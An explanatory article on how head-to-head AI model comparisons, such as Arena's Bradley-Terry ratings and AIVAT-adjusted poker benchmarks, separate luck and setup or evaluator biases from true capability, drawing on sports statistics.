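# Luck, setup advantages and capability in head-to-head comparisons of AI models

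## How wins and losses become ratings

In a head-to-head comparison, two AI models do the same task or play each other in a game, and evaluators record which one did better. They turn many such results into ratings, which are numbers whose differences predict how often one model beats another. The methods come from chess and other sports, where statisticians have long had to rank players who have not all played each other. The largest public source of such ratings for AI models is Arena, a website where people ask questions and vote between two models' answers. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and for a while was called LMArena.

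To cast a vote there, a user might ask for a short speech for a colleague's retirement. The site shows answers from two models side by side and hides the models' names. The user reads both and clicks on the one they prefer. The site reveals the names only after the vote. If the user chose the left answer and model A wrote it, the vote counts as a win for model A over model B.

A may have won because it writes better speeches. Capability is what a model can do on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions, once luck, setup advantage and evaluator preference are set aside. Luck is the part of a result that would change if someone reran the same comparison under the same conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so B might have written the better speech on a second try, and a reader torn between two answers might vote differently another time. A setup advantage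 is a lasting benefit to one side from the test conditions, such as the order of the answers, the format of the prompt or the tools a model can use. For example, users may tend to pick the answer on the left. Evaluator preference is a lasting tendency of voters, or of AI models judging in their place, to favour some kind of answer or some model. If Arena's visitors like long replies with headings, a model that writes them will win votes even when its content is no better.

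More votes reduce the effect of luck on ratings, because chance errors in opposite directions cancel. The effect of a setup advantage or an evaluator preference remains, because it keeps favoring the same model however many votes are collected.

### How Arena collects votes

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the site's founders chose pairwise votes because they could not hold a large crowd of strangers to one marking scheme, whereas almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. The site supplies no questions, so users ask whatever they like, and they can keep talking to both models until they prefer one. If they are still undecided, they can press "tie" or "both are bad". According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ratings. In a separate mode, users choose which two models to compare, and those votes do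 not count towards the leaderboard.

Arena also discards some votes before calculating ratings. It tightened its filters in July 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One filter caps the number of votes on prompts that many people submit word for word, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another removes conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which make up less than 4% of the total. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed users whose voting looks statistically arbitrary.

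LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch announcement by the research group that built the site, ranked nine models on 4,700 votes from a single week. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a rating of 1,527. Other leaderboards cover web development, search, images, video and agents, and the agent leaderboard uses behavioural signals as well as votes. Across the whole site, Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and over 10 million users a month. Arena is now a company, and it earns its money by selling evaluations to businesses and to the kind of AI developers whose models it ranks. It raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

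### Strengths, odds and Elo points

Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor one number, its strength, here written s. The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 75% chance means odds of three to one, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The Bradley-Terry model sets the log-odds equal to the difference in strength:

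log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B

Solved for the probability, the same statement reads:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Only differences in strength affect the prediction, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing, and whoever fits the ratings has to set one model's strength to an arbitrary value. A rating by itself therefore has no meaning outside the pool of competitors used to estimate it.

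Elo points are the same quantity on a different scale. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that chess federations adopted in the 1960s and 1970s. In its usual modern form, with R for a rating in Elo points, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A gap of 400 points thus means odds of ten to one, and one unit of s equals about 174 Elo points. Arena adds 1,000 to its ratings to bring them into the range familiar from chess, and describes the rescaling as purely cosmetic.

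| Rating gap (Elo points) | Odds for the stronger model | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

On the November 2026 leaderboard, the first-place model led the second by 7 points, which corresponds to winning 51 battles in 100. It led the fifteenth by 34 points, or about 55 battles in 100. In the launch week of 2023, the best of the nine models led the worst by 311 points, or about 86 battles in 100.

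### Fitting three models

In practice, the strengths are unknown and have to be estimated from the wins. Suppose three models have played 100 battles in each pairing, with no ties.

| Pairing | Actual wins | Wins predicted by the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 62.1–37.9 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 62.1–37.9 |
| A against C | 75–25 | 72.9–27.1 |

A rating system can compare two models that have not been matched against each other by adding log-odds, which is equivalent to multiplying odds. In the first two rows, A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1, and B beats C at the same odds. From those rows alone, A should beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

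But A and C did meet, and A won 75 times, so no set of three strengths reproduces all three rows exactly. The standard solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed wins, taken together, as probable as possible. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these are the strengths for which each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. A won 135 of its 200 battles, B won 100 and C won 65.

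The condition generally has no neat algebraic solution, but a short loop finds the answer. The loop uses p = e^s, so that A's chance against B is p_A / (p_A + p_B), and starts with p = 1 for all three models. In each round, the number of battles between a model and each opponent is divided by the sum of their current p values, and these results are added up. The model's new p is its total wins divided by that total. The first round gives 1.35, 1.00 and 0.65 for A, B and C. Further rounds settle at proportions of 1.64 to 1 to 0.61, which puts A 86 Elo points above B and B another 86 above C.

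The fitted ratings match all three totals but miss every row of the table by about two wins. A model's rating also depends on battles it took no part in. The 60–40 result between A and B alone implies a gap of 70 points, but the other 200 battles raised it to 86.

Because the fit is a compromise, the ratings depend on which pairs meet most often. Arena has deliberately matched similar models more often because they are hard to separate. To stop frequent pairings from dominating, Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair. The site introduced an improved version of the weighting in July 2025, partly to handle new models with few votes and retired models that can't collect more.

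### One game at a time, or all games at once

Chess federations do not refit everything after each tournament. They use an online method, which updates ratings as results come in:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The expected score is the win probability from the Elo formula, and the actual score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K sets how far a single game can move a rating. With K at 32, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A large K suits a beginner who is improving quickly. Federations use a smaller K for established players, whose form is steadier.

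Arena first used this online method, which gives recent battles more weight than early ones. If models A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, and A wins ten battles in a row and then loses ten, A finishes about 130 points behind B despite the 10–10 record. If A loses the first ten and wins the next ten, it finishes about 130 points ahead. This may be reasonable for chess players, since someone who has just lost ten games in a row may have got worse, but a fixed AI model doesn't change and users' questions reach it in no particular order, so the 130-point gap is luck.

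LMSYS noticed considerable variability of this sort and first tried to tune K, then recomputed the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. In December 2023 it replaced the online method with a batch fit, a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the votes at once. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena*, the post that announced the change, gives two reasons why chess practice did not carry over. Chess federations receive results from all over the world and need a calculation that works piecemeal, whereas Arena holds the complete history of every battle. Chess players also change, while most AI models stay as they were on release. Under the new method the average ratings hardly moved and the ranking stayed almost the same, but the ratings became more stable and their error margins more accurate.

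LMSYS acknowledged that the assumption of unchanging models can fail, because a company can alter a model hosted on its own servers without telling anyone. LMSYS therefore rated dated versions separately where it could. The online method can be useful when competitors do change. Arena describes it as never converging, which is "the benefit, and drawback", because the ratings track changes in a competitor's strength but never settle even if that strength stays constant. Arena used the method for RedTeam Arena, which rates human players alongside models.

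### Ties

The basic formula covers only wins and losses. In its December 2023 system, LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, as chess does. Other options are to leave ties out or to add a parameter for them, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. In their version, A wins only if the comparison favours it by more than some threshold t. The log-odds of a win are s_A − s_B − t for A and s_B − s_A − t for B, and the remaining probability is the probability of a tie.

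The way ties are counted affects the rating gap. Suppose A wins 40 battles, B wins 20, and 40 end in ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a score of 60 out of 100 and a lead of 70 Elo points. Dropping the ties gives A two thirds of the remaining battles and a lead of 120 points. The threshold method gives a lead of 85 points.

Arena's ratings also spread out when ties are excluded. On a text leaderboard from autumn 2026 that includes ties, Arena rated the top model at 1,526 and another Google model, near tenth place, at 1,497. Without ties, it rated them at 1,550 and 1,514. Excluding ties removed about a quarter of the votes and widened the gap from 29 points to 36, though neither model had changed. Rating gaps from two leaderboards are comparable only if both treat ties the same way.

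### Standard errors, confidence intervals and the bootstrap

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and another batch of votes would have produced a somewhat different one. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate. For a simple win rate p over n independent battles, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With 60 wins in 100 battles, it is 4.9 percentage points.

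A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If someone repeated the comparison many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. For the 60 wins, the interval runs from 50% to 70%. In Elo points that is a lead of 70, give or take 70, so a hundred votes are barely enough to show that A is ahead.

Battles against third parties make the estimated gap between two models slightly more precise. In the three-model example, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 35 points using only their own 100 battles, and about 30 when the fit includes their battles with C. Arena still uses old battles against models that have since left the leaderboard for the same reason.

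*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its rating code, includes a worked example on public voting data. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, has a rating of 1,124.1 with a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, or 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of 1,117.6 to 1,130.5. An earlier preview of the same model has a variance of 65.7, so its interval is more than twice as wide.

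Halving the width of a rating's confidence interval takes roughly four times as many votes. On the autumn 2026 leaderboard, a model with 819 votes had a margin of ±21 points, one with 4,273 votes had ±10, and one with 20,779 votes had ±5. Arena also shows a rank spread beside each rating, which is the range of positions compatible with the models' confidence intervals.

The simple formula no longer applies directly to a fit with hundreds of models, but the bootstrap can still produce confidence intervals by repeated resampling. In the three-model example, this means drawing 300 battles at random from the original 300, allowing the same battle to come up more than once, and refitting the ratings. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for a rating serves as its confidence interval. Resampling the existing votes is meant to imitate the variation that a fresh batch from the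 same source would show.

LMSYS had also used its 1,000 reshuffled orderings to calculate error margins, which came out too wide because they included the order effects of the online method. The Bradley-Terry fit removed that problem. Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with a formula called the sandwich estimator, which remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes imperfectly. They preferred the formula because its intervals were smaller. The public leaderboard kept using the bootstrap until July 2025, when Arena replaced it with a closed-form calculation that gave nearly identical intervals with much less computation.

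All these methods measure only luck. They estimate how much a rating would change with new votes from the same crowd on the same site. If that crowd prefers answers with headings, more votes will narrow the interval around a rating that includes the effect of that preference.

### Adding setup and evaluator terms

To deal with lasting influences, the analyst has to write them into the formula:

log-odds(A beats B) = (s_A − s_B) + setup terms + evaluator terms

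The right-hand side determines a probability, and the result of each battle is then random, like the toss of a weighted coin. The equation therefore needs no separate term for luck. Each added term is a coefficient multiplied by a number that describes the battle, such as +1 if A is on the left and −1 if B is. Arena uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate the coefficients and the models' strengths together from the same votes.

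Suppose appearing on the left raises a model's log-odds of winning by 0.1, or 17 Elo points. If two models were equally strong, the one on the left would win 52.5% of their battles. A model 10 Elo points stronger than its opponent would lose slightly more than half of the battles in which it appeared on the right.

Arena applied this method in May 2026, when it began counting votes from a new source. The site had been converting 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena found two biases in those votes. Users favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its company had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit. The second bias could be a setup advantage, if models continue more smoothly from text like their own, or an evaluator preference, if users have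 grown used to a certain style. The added term adjusts for the effect in either case but can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Arena's style control likewise adds terms for differences in length and formatting.

An added term can measure a condition's effect only if the condition varies. If A were on the left in every battle, no calculation could separate A's strength from the benefit of that position. Any lasting influence left out of the equation becomes part of s_A and s_B and can't be distinguished from capability.

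In 2023, LMSYS split the votes for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, between two dated versions. The March version scored 1201, 49 points above its June replacement. Users might have preferred the older version, but the timing of the votes could also have affected the gap. The March version had left the site at the end of June, so its votes came from earlier users, who may have had different questions and habits, and it had never faced the models that arrived later. Refitting the old votes could not separate these explanations, so LMSYS put the March version back on the site, where it faced its successor and other models. After 1,000 new votes, its win rate was holding up.

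## How much of a result is luck

The amount of luck in a result depends on what changes when someone reruns the comparison. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and A gets 62 right and B gets 58. If the evaluator asked the same questions again, both scores would probably change a little because of prediction noise, the variation in how a model answers the same question. If the evaluator wrote 100 new questions of the same kind and difficulty, the scores would also change because of data noise, the variation that arises because some sets of questions happen to suit A and others suit B.

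On Arena, a rerun would also bring a different voter. One voter's personal taste counts as luck because the next voter may not share it, but a taste that most voters share would affect every rerun, so it counts as an evaluator preference. Each vote usually has its own question, pair of answers and voter, so the standard errors calculated from the votes cover the luck from all three without showing how much comes from each. In card games, a rerun brings a new deal, and in poker the luck of the deal can easily outweigh a difference in skill over thousands of hands.

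### Prediction noise and data noise

For questions with right and wrong answers, a little algebra gives the split between prediction noise and data noise. Let p(x) be a model's chance of answering question x correctly, and let m be the average of p(x) over all the questions the evaluator could have drawn. The model then answers a randomly drawn question correctly with probability m. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the variance of the score on that question is m(1 − m). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.

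On a fixed question, the answer varies with variance p(x)(1 − p(x)). Averaged over questions, this is the prediction variance. The data variance is the variance of p(x) itself, which measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. Written out, the two are:

prediction variance = m − average of p(x)²

data variance = average of p(x)² − m²

The terms in p(x)² cancel when the lines are added, which leaves m − m², or m(1 − m):

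total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of half the questions and a 30% chance on each of the rest. Its average score is 60% and its total variance is 0.24, of which 0.15 is prediction variance and 0.09 is data variance. On a benchmark of 100 questions with one answer each, the standard error of its score is the square root of 0.24/100, or 4.9 percentage points. If the evaluator collects ten answers to each question and averages them, the prediction variance shrinks to a tenth and the standard error falls to 3.2 points. Even with unlimited answers, the standard error can't fall below 3.0 points, because the data variance remains and only more questions reduce its effect.

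### Comparing two models on the same questions

Data noise matters less in a comparison, because two models can face the same questions. If B sits an easier exam than A, B may score higher for that reason alone. If both sit the same exam, an easy set of questions helps both. Paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the models on each question and analysing those differences:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

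The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If A and B each have the 90% and 30% chances from the example above, on the same questions, the data noise in their difference is zero. The prediction noise of both models remains, because each model generates its answers independently.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. The method, all-pairs comparison, takes every pair of models with results on a benchmark, matches their answers question by question and calculates the noise in the difference between their scores. For most benchmarks, the total noise in a paired comparison was easy to predict from accuracy alone. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference between two similar models' scores is about the same as the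 standard error of one model's score.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model of question difficulty, in which AI models find many questions either very easy or very hard. Under this assumption, the total variance of one AI model's score is half data variance and half prediction variance. When two AI models that are equally likely to answer each question correctly are compared, the data variance cancels out of the difference between their scores, and their prediction variances add up to the total variance of one model's score.

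HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, shows how much the choice of method matters. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.25/164, or about 4 points. An unpaired comparison treats the two models' scores as unrelated and multiplies this by the square root of 2, which gives about 6 points. By the usual 5% standard, a gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors, here 11 points, before an evaluator treats it as more than luck. Wang's figures for typical pairs are:

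| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes the prediction noise, so either step alone leaves much of the total noise. Wang found that paired prediction noise is usually larger than paired data noise, which is why averaging helps so much once the comparison is paired. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the paired data error was typically less than half the prediction error. The difference can be greater for closely related models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, the companion website *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals*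 (2026) reports a paired total error of 1.9 points and a paired data error of 0.22 points for model versions saved during training. A developer comparing two such versions could detect a gap as small as 3.7 points with one answer per task, or about 0.4 points with unlimited answers.

These findings come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang leaves open whether they apply to other kinds of evaluation. The rule of thumb also fails on multiple-choice tests when models score little better than guessing. If a benchmark contains clusters of related questions, the true errors may be larger than the calculated ones.

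Averaging also changes what the comparison measures, because a model's average score doesn't show how well it would do with many tries at each question. Suppose A has a 10% chance of solving each question, while B always solves half the questions and never solves the others. B averages 50% and A averages 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, a user can let each model try many times, and A will eventually solve everything while B stays at 50%. Wang also considers two models with 60% and 61% chances of answering each true-or-false question correctly. An evaluator with enough answers can establish that the second is better, but both would score 100% if each submitted its most frequent answer after many tries.

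Paired errors don't fit easily on a leaderboard, because each one describes a pair of models and a leaderboard has one line per model. Two versions of the same model may agree on nearly every question, so even a small gap between them is informative. The same gap between either version and an unrelated model may be mostly noise. Wang points out that no single margin of error listed for a model can be right for both comparisons, and recommends that benchmark builders publish the noise for every pair.

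### Why a fixed random seed does not remove luck

A language model's random choices usually come from a number generator, and the seed is its starting number. With the same seed and software, the model can give the same answers every time. An evaluator who reruns the test then sees no variation, even though another seed would have produced another score. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model. A developer who changes the model slightly gets a new set of random choices, and can't tell from one run whether the score moved because of the change or because of luck.

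Data noise, the luck of which questions are in the test, remains even when each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and B gets 52. With another 100 questions, each count would typically move by about 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that B is better.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, has a similar limit. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found mostly prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and mostly data noise at 0.2, with about the same total noise at both settings. At the lower temperature, a model is more consistent on each question, but its results differ more from one question to another.

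Some evaluators run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores as the margin of error, which captures only prediction noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks with fewer than 100 questions, for basing its confidence intervals on this noise. The method is appropriate when the questions themselves are the goal, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a list of famous unsolved problems, but most benchmarks are meant to measure an ability that extends beyond their questions.

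### Skill and chance in sports records

An evaluator can put the same question to a model a thousand times, but nobody can replay a football season. Sports statisticians instead estimate luck from the spread of teams' records. If chance is unrelated to skill, the variances add:

variance of records = variance of skill + variance due to chance

If all teams were equal, every game would be a coin toss, and chance alone would give a team's share of wins over n games a variance of 0.25/n. *Ludometrics* (2018) describes how the writer Michael Mauboussin divides this figure by the variance of the actual records to get the share due to luck. For 22 games in English professional rugby, the chance variance is 0.25/22, or 0.0114. *The Relative Importance of Ability, Luck and Motivation in Team Sports* (2021) compares this with the rest of the variation in teams' performance and attributes roughly equal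 parts to luck, effort and ability.

*Ludometrics* objects that a team's record also depends on which opponents it met, so an easy schedule can look like skill under this method. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, avoided the problem by directly estimating the strengths of teams in the four major North American leagues. They used betting odds for about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016. The odds give an estimate of each team's chance of winning before the game, which the result alone does not, and these estimates agreed well with how often teams actually won. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry-type model with a term for home advantage and team strengths that could change from week to week.

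| League | Games in a season | Spread of strengths (log-odds) | Better team wins at a neutral venue | Share of luck in season records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball (MLB) | 162 | 0.18 | 56% | 43% |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 82 | 0.25 | 57% | 45% |
| American football (NFL) | 16 | 0.56 | 64% | 46% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 82 | 0.66 | 67% | 11% |

The spread is the standard deviation of team strength, and the fourth column gives the better team's median chance of winning in simulated games between random pairs. The last column is calculated from the spread and the season length, assuming that teams meet average opponents at neutral venues. In baseball, a spread of 0.18 in log-odds corresponds to about 4.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, and luck over 162 games adds a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Squaring these gives variances of about 20 for team strength and 15 for luck, so luck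 accounts for 15 of the total 35.

A single baseball game is much closer to a coin toss than a single American football game, but a baseball season has ten times as many games, so luck accounts for about the same share of both leagues' final records. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) reports a similar pattern from a different calculation. The strongest team finishes with the best record about 31% of the time in baseball, 30% in American football and 32% in ice hockey, compared with 45% in basketball. Lopez and colleagues estimated that baseball's playoffs would need series of about 75 games to favour the strongest teams as reliably as basketball's seven-game series do.

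### Regression to the mean

The same split of variance gives the best estimate of a team's true strength from its record. Write the observed record as o = t + e, where t is the team's true win rate and e is the chance error. The best straight-line prediction of t from o has a slope equal to the covariance of t and o divided by the variance of o. Since e is unrelated to t, that covariance is just the variance of t. The prediction is therefore:

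expected t = average + r × (o − average), with r = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

The factor r is the share of skill in the records. It is below 1 whenever chance plays any part, so the estimate is closer to the average than the record is. In baseball r is 0.57, so a team that wins 60% of its games has an expected true win rate of about 56%. For a basketball team with the same record, r is 0.89 and the estimate is about 59%. If both teams keep their true strength, their next records will probably fall towards these figures. This effect, called regression to the mean, happens because a record far above average is more likely to include good luck than bad.

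Benchmark scores behave the same way. Suppose the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. Then r is 9/34, or 0.26, and a model that scores 8 points above the group's average is probably only about 2 points better than average. With a standard error of 1 point, r would be 0.9 and the estimate would be about 7 points.

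Regression to the mean would occur even if no team's true strength changed, so it is different from a real change in strength. Lopez and colleagues found that teams' estimated strengths move between 31% and 46% of the way back to the league average from one season to the next. One reason they give is the draft, which brings true strengths closer together because the weakest teams usually get first choice of new players.

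One record can also contain parts with different amounts of luck. In baseball, a player's batting average is the product of how often they make contact and how often that contact becomes a hit. *Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates* (2026) finds that the contact rate behaves like a skill and the rate of hits per contact largely like noise. A forecaster who adjusts the two rates separately can pull the second further towards the average across players than the first.

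### Playing the same cards twice

In poker, organisers can remove some of the luck by controlling the deal. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* (Littman and Zinkevich) describes matches of 1,000 hands played in duplicate. After two programs played a match, the organisers reset them and had them play the same sequence of cards with their seats reversed. If good cards gave a program an extra 50 chips in the first match, they gave its opponent the same help in the second, so averaging the two matches cancels that part of the luck. Chess organisers can likewise replay an opening with the colours swapped.

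Some comparisons of language models now use duplicate deals. Softmax, which runs a poker ladder for AI players, deals hands in pairs from the same shuffled deck and rotates the players' seats between them. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan et al., 2026) describes a larger test on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. Ten models took part, and each pair played 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 900,000 hands.

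The mirrored hands don't stay identical, because the models may act differently with the same cards. One might fold a weak hand on which the other bluffs, and later cards then have different consequences. The models in Game Arena could also remember earlier hands within a series of 100 and adapt to their opponent, so hands in the same series are not independent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore calculated confidence intervals with a block bootstrap, which resamples whole series instead of single hands.

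### Subtracting the luck of the cards

AIVAT, which Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *AIVAT*, introduced, goes further by estimating how lucky each event was and correcting the result for it. In a simple case, a player gets a strong hand in one deal out of four and a weak hand in the others. The evaluator estimates that a strong hand is worth 7 chips and a weak one −1. Before the deal, the expected value is 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × (−1), or 1 chip. The correction is the expected value before the event minus the estimated value after it:

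correction = E[u] − u(o)

Here u(o) is the estimated value of the outcome o. A player dealt the strong hand gets a correction of 1 − 7, or −6 chips, so a win of 10 chips counts as 4. A player dealt the weak hand gets a correction of +2. Over many deals, the corrections average 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2, which is zero.

The corrections average zero even when the estimates are poor. If the evaluator had wrongly valued the strong hand at 15 chips, the expected value would be 3 and the corrections would be −12 and +4, which also average zero. A bad estimate makes the corrected results noisier, but they remain unbiased, meaning that they don't favour either player in the long run.

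The full method repeats this calculation for every chance event in a hand, including the shared cards the dealer turns up later. It also does the same for the decisions of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Good poker players act partly at random, for example by bluffing with a certain hand three times in ten, so the action they happen to choose can be lucky or unlucky for an opponent. Finally, AIVAT replaces the private cards held by a player with a known strategy with an average over all the cards they could have held, weighted by how likely each was to lead to the same actions.

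Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on 44,852 hands that professionals played against DeepStack, a poker program. DeepStack won 49 big blinds (compulsory bets) per 100 hands (bb/100) in chips, with a 95% margin of ±22. With AIVAT, the estimate was 49 ± 4. Against one professional, Dmitry Lesnoy, the program was 9 bb/100 behind in chips but 41 ± 14 ahead after the correction. Over the whole match, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%. Because the number of hands needed for a given margin grows with the square of the standard deviation, this is equivalent to having 44 times as many hands.

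The guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses the value estimates before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrated this by fitting the value estimates to the hands they were evaluating, 10,000 hands between professionals and another program, Pluribus. In one version, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By optimising for significance, they could also make any chosen player appear to have won or to have lost.

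### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, March 2026) applied AIVAT to language models. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program far stronger than human professionals. The program approximates a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like this is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Every model lost after the luck adjustment. GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model, did best at −16 bb/100. For comparison, strong professionals win about 5 bb/100 in their usual games.

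The adjustment reversed some results. GPT-5.4 finished 29.1 bb/100 ahead in chips. Averaging over the hands its opponent could have held reduced this to 5.5. AIVAT then subtracted 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for lucky actions by the opponent, which left −17.8. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, went from 20.9 ahead to 20.4 behind.

Provost and colleagues state that AIVAT reduces the standard deviation to about a third, so an evaluator needs about ten times fewer hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), a later study that used the same benchmark, reports that about 30 times fewer are needed. Either reduction would save a lot of money and time, since GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time.

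Enough luck remains that most gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant. In the table below, the standard error of each gap is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors, which treats their matches as independent. The last column divides the gap by its standard error, and a value below 1.96 means the gap is not significant at the usual 5% level.

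| Model | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard error | Gap to the next model, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
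| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −107.9 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | – |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-4 are clearly ahead of the model ranked directly below them. Models further apart can still differ clearly. For example, GPT-5.3 with extra high reasoning leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.9 standard errors, though it leads Claude Opus 4.5 by only about one. Near the bottom of the ranking, Grok 4 and GPT-4o are indistinguishable from a simple program that folds whenever it can. That program lost 64.6 big blinds per 100 hands.

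The standard errors here come from the benchmark's detailed results. The ± figures in its main table are harder to compare, because they show one standard error for some models and 1.96 standard errors for others. For example, the table shows ±8.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, whose standard error is 4.4, and ±3.7 for GPT-5.4, whose standard error is 3.7.

Some of the remaining error is prediction noise. AIVAT can correct for the random choices of GTO Wizard AI because the evaluators know how likely it was to take each action. They don't know these probabilities for the language models, so a model that happens to choose a good bluff still gets full credit for it.

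## Advantages of side and order

In some contests, one side has an advantage no matter who takes it. Football teams do better at home, chess players score better with the white pieces, and some AI models used as judges favour whichever answer they read first. This is the easiest kind of setup advantage to correct, because the competitors can swap places.

### Home advantage in the Bradley-Terry model

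The statisticians Davidson and Beaver added an order term to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977. Their version has one extra number, here written h, for the value of the better side:

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B + h, when A is at home

log-odds(A beats B) = s_A − s_B − h, when B is at home

Suppose A beats B in 70 of 100 home games and 40 of 100 away games. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41. Half their sum is A's lead in strength, 0.22 or 38 Elo points, and half their difference is the home advantage h, 0.63 or 109 Elo points. With more teams, maximum likelihood sets h so that the predicted number of home wins across all games equals the actual number. Current software, such as the package that *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes, offers home advantage as a standard option.

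Rating systems that update after every game can use a preset value for the advantage. The World Football Elo Ratings, an unofficial ranking of national teams, add 100 points to the home team's rating when calculating the expected score. If two teams have equal ratings, the home team's expected score is 64%. In a friendly match between them, where K is 20, a one-goal win earns the home team 7 points or the away team 13 (bigger wins earn more). FIFA's official men's ranking also uses a modified Elo formula but does not adjust for home advantage.

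The first move in chess is worth much less. Lichess, a free chess website, treats a game between a 1500-rated player with White and a 1511-rated player with Black as balanced. On the Elo scale, that 11-point advantage gives White an expected score of 51.6% against an equally rated opponent.

### Randomising, estimating or swapping

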